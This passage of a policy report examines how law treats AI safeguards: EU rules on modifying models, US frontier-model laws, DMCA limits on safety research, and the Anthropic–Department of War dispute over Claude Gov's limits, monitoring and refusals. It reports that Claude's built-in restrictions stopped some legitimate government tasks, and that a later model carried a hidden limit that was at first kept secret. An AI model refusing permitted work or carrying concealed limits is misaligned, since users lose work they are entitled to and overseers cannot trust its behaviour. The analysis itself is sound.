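The rules are much looser for changes to a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies a chatbot. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission proposed that someone who modifies such a model should count as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

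Removing refusals needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power. A person could therefore do it without becoming the model's provider, while someone who used far more computing power to teach the model Finnish might have to take on a provider's duties. The Commission needed a test that companies could apply easily, and computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Those who build a model without refusals into a high-risk product can still come under Article 25. Someone who only runs one for private purposes has hardly any duties under the Act.

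### Frontier laws and the White House accord

US states have focused on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to disclose how they manage serious risks and to report certain safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The largest of these must also follow the safety framework they publish. The law lets them drop a safeguard described there by changing the framework, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

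Many removals would still go unnoticed. A framework describes safeguards in general terms, so a company could weaken one filter without rewriting the framework. Under SB 53, an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If an employee secretly removed a safeguard and was caught before anyone was harmed, the company wouldn't have to report it on that ground.

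New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar law that starts the same day and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. The audits are the most useful of these measures for detecting removal, because an auditor can check whether a documented safeguard is actually running.

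The White House accord of September 2026 deals with internal controls more directly but is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027 and could include a rule that no single employee may switch off a safeguard.

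None of these measures makes removal itself illegal. A general ban would be as impractical in law as in a software project. A more sensible law would require a second approval and a record whenever a developer removes a safeguard.

### Copyright law and safety research

One US law does forbid circumvention itself. Section 1201 of the DMCA, passed in 1998 with pirated films and music in mind, prohibits breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and selling tools to do so. Microsoft used the DMCA in its lawsuit, and a login system that protects a company's software fits the law's description of such a measure fairly well.

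A refusal doesn't fit Section 1201's definition of an access control well. When a chatbot declines to explain how to make a weapon, it isn't blocking access to an existing copyrighted text, and a person who has downloaded the weights already has access to the model. Section 1201 is therefore unlikely to cover most models stripped of their safeguards, whether or not copyright protects weights. But its limits are uncertain enough to worry researchers who probe commercial systems for flaws, because they may not know which barriers count as access controls.

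Every three years, US copyright officials can grant exemptions from section 1201. One already protects good-faith research into computer security. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another to cover good-faith studies of bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models, but the officials refused. They accepted that the research was valuable, but concluded that the main obstacles to it were the companies' terms of service and the risk of losing an account, not section 1201. Some of the methods that researchers described, such as testing a model with unusual prompts, probably didn't break the section.

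The decision gave researchers some reassurance about copyright, but even a full exemption would have left them exposed to the hacking law and to claims for breach of contract. In an open letter in March 2024, AI researchers had asked companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Without that promise, independent testers depend on permission from the company whose safeguards they are testing, and that company may not welcome the results.

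## What happens when a government customer demands that limits be dropped?

A customer who dislikes a developer's limits can usually accept them, ask for an exception or buy from someone else. A government can also use its legal powers against the developer. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its limits on military use but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude products it fears someone might sabotage. By the end of September, one federal court had struck down the designation under one law, and another had upheld it under a different law.

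### The safeguards in Claude Gov

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The August 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes Claude Gov's safeguards, and the government did not dispute the description.

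Some protection came from training. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Anthropic has also disabled a few tasks, such as making nuclear or biological weapons.

Claude Gov had much weaker monitoring than the commercial product. Its monitor gave prompts a risk score but could not block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

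The remaining safeguard was a use policy. By January 2026 the version for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify a target, decide to attack and launch the weapon by itself. Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or see how the department used the model. If an officer had connected Claude Gov to an autonomous drone and the model had not refused, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it, and could then have complained of a breach of contract.

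None of this had worried the department before. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it had awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### From "all lawful uses" to the designations

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and agree to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Between December and early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract wording. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract to buy AI services.

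The argument was also becoming public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. News reports described the negotiations, and some quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised them, and he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic did not agree by then, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger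 to national security even though the second implied that it was essential.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it, such as the department, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to make the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

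The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Within days, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

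Hegseth had acted under two laws in the US Code, section 3252 and section 4713, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit.

### The department's case

Michael's memo focused on control. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought someone had crossed one of its limits. The department would then be relying on a hostile supplier's black box, which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

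The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Its lawyers argued instead that the company could secretly alter a future version before delivering it. The new claim is technically more plausible, because even a developer can't fully explain what a set of weights will do, and a customer can't test the model in every situation.

The department also worried that Claude might refuse an order. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The commercial version of Claude had refused some CDC prompts, but training also shaped Claude Gov's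 behaviour, and a refusal during a battle could lead to deaths.

Michael gave two further reasons for distrust. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive made the comment to one of the department's software suppliers, and the record does not show whether it concerned ethics, the law or the model's abilities. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

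The last argument was about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the armed forces do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed a brief supporting the department in the D.C. case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling the military an essential system and then reserving control over lawful uses of it.

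This is the department's best argument, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. But it works better for weapons than for surveillance, because mass surveillance of Americans could affect the voters who are supposed to hold the government to account, and they may not know it is happening.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic mainly argued that Claude was not good enough for the uses it restricted. Amodei told the department that the model was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented the limits as a judgement about "how these particular models behave", not as a challenge to the department's military expertise.

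The company also had moral and political reasons, which more reliable models would not necessarily change. It argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent them. It also said that giving up the two limits would betray the purpose its founders had created it for.

Anthropic presented detailed evidence about its control over the models it supplies, and the government did not rebut it. Once the company supplies a model to the department or one of its main contractors, it has no access to it and cannot see prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The weights do not change by themselves, so a new version requires a complete replacement. Before each replacement, the department and outside cloud companies test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and the department decides whether to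 install it.

This answers Michael's original fear well, but only partly answers the fear of refusals. A copy that Anthropic cannot access still contains whatever refusals the company trained into it. The "all lawful uses" wording that the department demanded would not have removed those refusals either, because it would have changed what the department was permitted to do with Claude, not the model's weights.

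Both sides also based arguments on the model's unpredictability. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas observed that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic agreed that its model was unpredictable and concluded that nobody should yet trust it to kill. The judges suggested that the unpredictability, together with the department's distrust of the vendor, could justify excluding Anthropic. But every current language model is unpredictable, and in California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left the department's distrust as the reason to exclude Anthropic in particular.

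Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used security law instead.

### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech substantially motivated the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

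The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have been enough on its own. Lin rejected this, partly because the two limits had existed for two years without anyone in the department recording a supply chain concern. She also relied on the department's own documents, in which Michael had written that Anthropic's risk level rose when it began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". That wording is stronger evidence than the timing, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the demand in the same statement, so the punishment the next day could have been a response to either.

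Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read this as aimed at covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The department had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had seriously considered a milder measure.

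The D.C. Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority opinion, written by Katsas and joined by Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713, citing Claude's built-in restrictions and the dispute over the overseas operation. The majority acknowledged that the technology could be misused but concluded that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

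| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The section 4713 designation |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why the department acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
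| Was the notice adequate? | No, the company should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, the company had prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different measures. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review actions under section 4713, so Lin could not have decided whether that designation was lawful. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the section 3252 designation or Trump's ban. Section 4713's wording also makes it easier to apply than section 3252 to an American supplier with no hostile purpose, because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. It also lets the department delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

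The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the difference in wording does not explain, because the First Amendment is the same in both courts. The D.C. majority asked whether the department had punished Anthropic for supporting more regulation of AI, and found that it had not. Lin looked instead at the company's public criticism of the department during the dispute. Michael's memo fits her account of the motive better, since he listed the company's conduct in the press among his reasons. But the majority reasonably noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the department acted only after the company refused the term.

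The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it. Other federal agencies may use Claude, and a defence contractor may use it for unrelated business. Hegseth's wider ban on contractors was the weakest measure, and the government's lawyers conceded that no law authorised it. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means and did not order it to buy anything from Anthropic.

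### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, dissented in the D.C. case. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online case summary from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, her dissent concerned the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary describes her as arguing that Anthropic met the definition, but this is almost certainly an error, because the majority reached that conclusion and she voted against it.

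Despite her view of the merits, the same three judges had refused Anthropic's request in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war. Anthropic's own estimate of the harm was much higher. It told the California court that the government's measures together could cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026.

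On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also objects that the department did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

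Others are also concerned about the ruling's reach. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements describe the threats it had in mind. Those statements matter because a word such as "manipulate" can cover almost anything a supplier does to its own product.

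The request was still undecided in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but they show that a panel's decision is not always final. The government's separate appeal against Lin's March injunction is before the federal appeals court for the western states. The two sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

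The government has meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. In April the company discussed its Mythos model with White House officials, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying it. Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur. They may instead have considered Mythos useful enough to accept the risk, but that would be hard to reconcile with a finding that no measure milder than exclusion was available.

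### The "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department with AI. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo dated 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the department were telling the public "straight up lies".

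Amodei was not a neutral judge, since he had just lost the department's business to a rival. But his criticism raises a fair question about what such a layer can do. If OpenAI controls a filter that can block a military request, it has more practical power over operations than Anthropic had, because Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything. The department would then have accepted from OpenAI the kind of interruption it said it feared from Anthropic. If the layer only records requests, or if the department can override it, interruption is less likely, but the layer also provides less protection. Anyone judging the agreement would need to know who operates the layer, what it blocks and who can switch it off.

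Anthropic's two contractual limits prohibited certain uses by the department but could not block them. A technical filter can block a request but may fail to detect a prohibited use. For example, compiling a list of addresses could be part of a disaster relief plan or a surveillance programme, and the individual requests might look the same.

Other suppliers seem to have resisted less. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of them had raised its concerns, and his January instruction required the "any lawful use" term in all the department's AI contracts. If officials followed that instruction, every company that has signed since has accepted the wording Anthropic refused. However, some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case.

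### Oversight or vulnerability?

A supplier's limit can provide oversight if the customer knows about it before buying and someone other than the customer can tell when it has been broken. It becomes a vulnerability if it can interrupt the customer's work without warning, or if the supplier can change it secretly. By this standard, Anthropic's two contract limits were poor oversight, because the company could not see whether the department obeyed them. They were not much of a vulnerability either, because they were public and could not interrupt the department's work.

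The arrangement Michael described, in which an officer would call Anthropic for permission during an operation, would be a vulnerability because a commander can't wait for a company's executives to respond. The government and Anthropic could meet the same need by agreeing on exceptions in advance and keeping a record that an independent official could inspect later.

Trained refusals are harder to classify. A refusal to help make a nerve agent protects people whether the user is a criminal or a soldier, but the same training might lead Claude to reject a legitimate request about treating nerve agent casualties. The department can reduce that risk by testing the model on its planned tasks, as it already does, and declining to install a version that fails.

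The department's most serious remaining worry is secret changes to the model, and Anthropic's later conduct gave that worry some support. Claude Fable 5, released three months after the designations, had a hidden limit on rival AI development. The limit had nothing to do with Claude Gov, and Anthropic soon stopped hiding it, but it showed that the company was willing to weaken a model secretly when it thought the reason was good enough. A buyer of any model could reasonably demand a contractual ban on hidden limits, backed by independent tests of each new version.

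Such a ban would not settle who should decide about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department says the elected government should decide, acting within the law, while Anthropic says a supplier may refuse uses that the law has not yet adapted to. Congress could resolve much of the dispute by writing its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had prohibited, and the limits would apply to every supplier.
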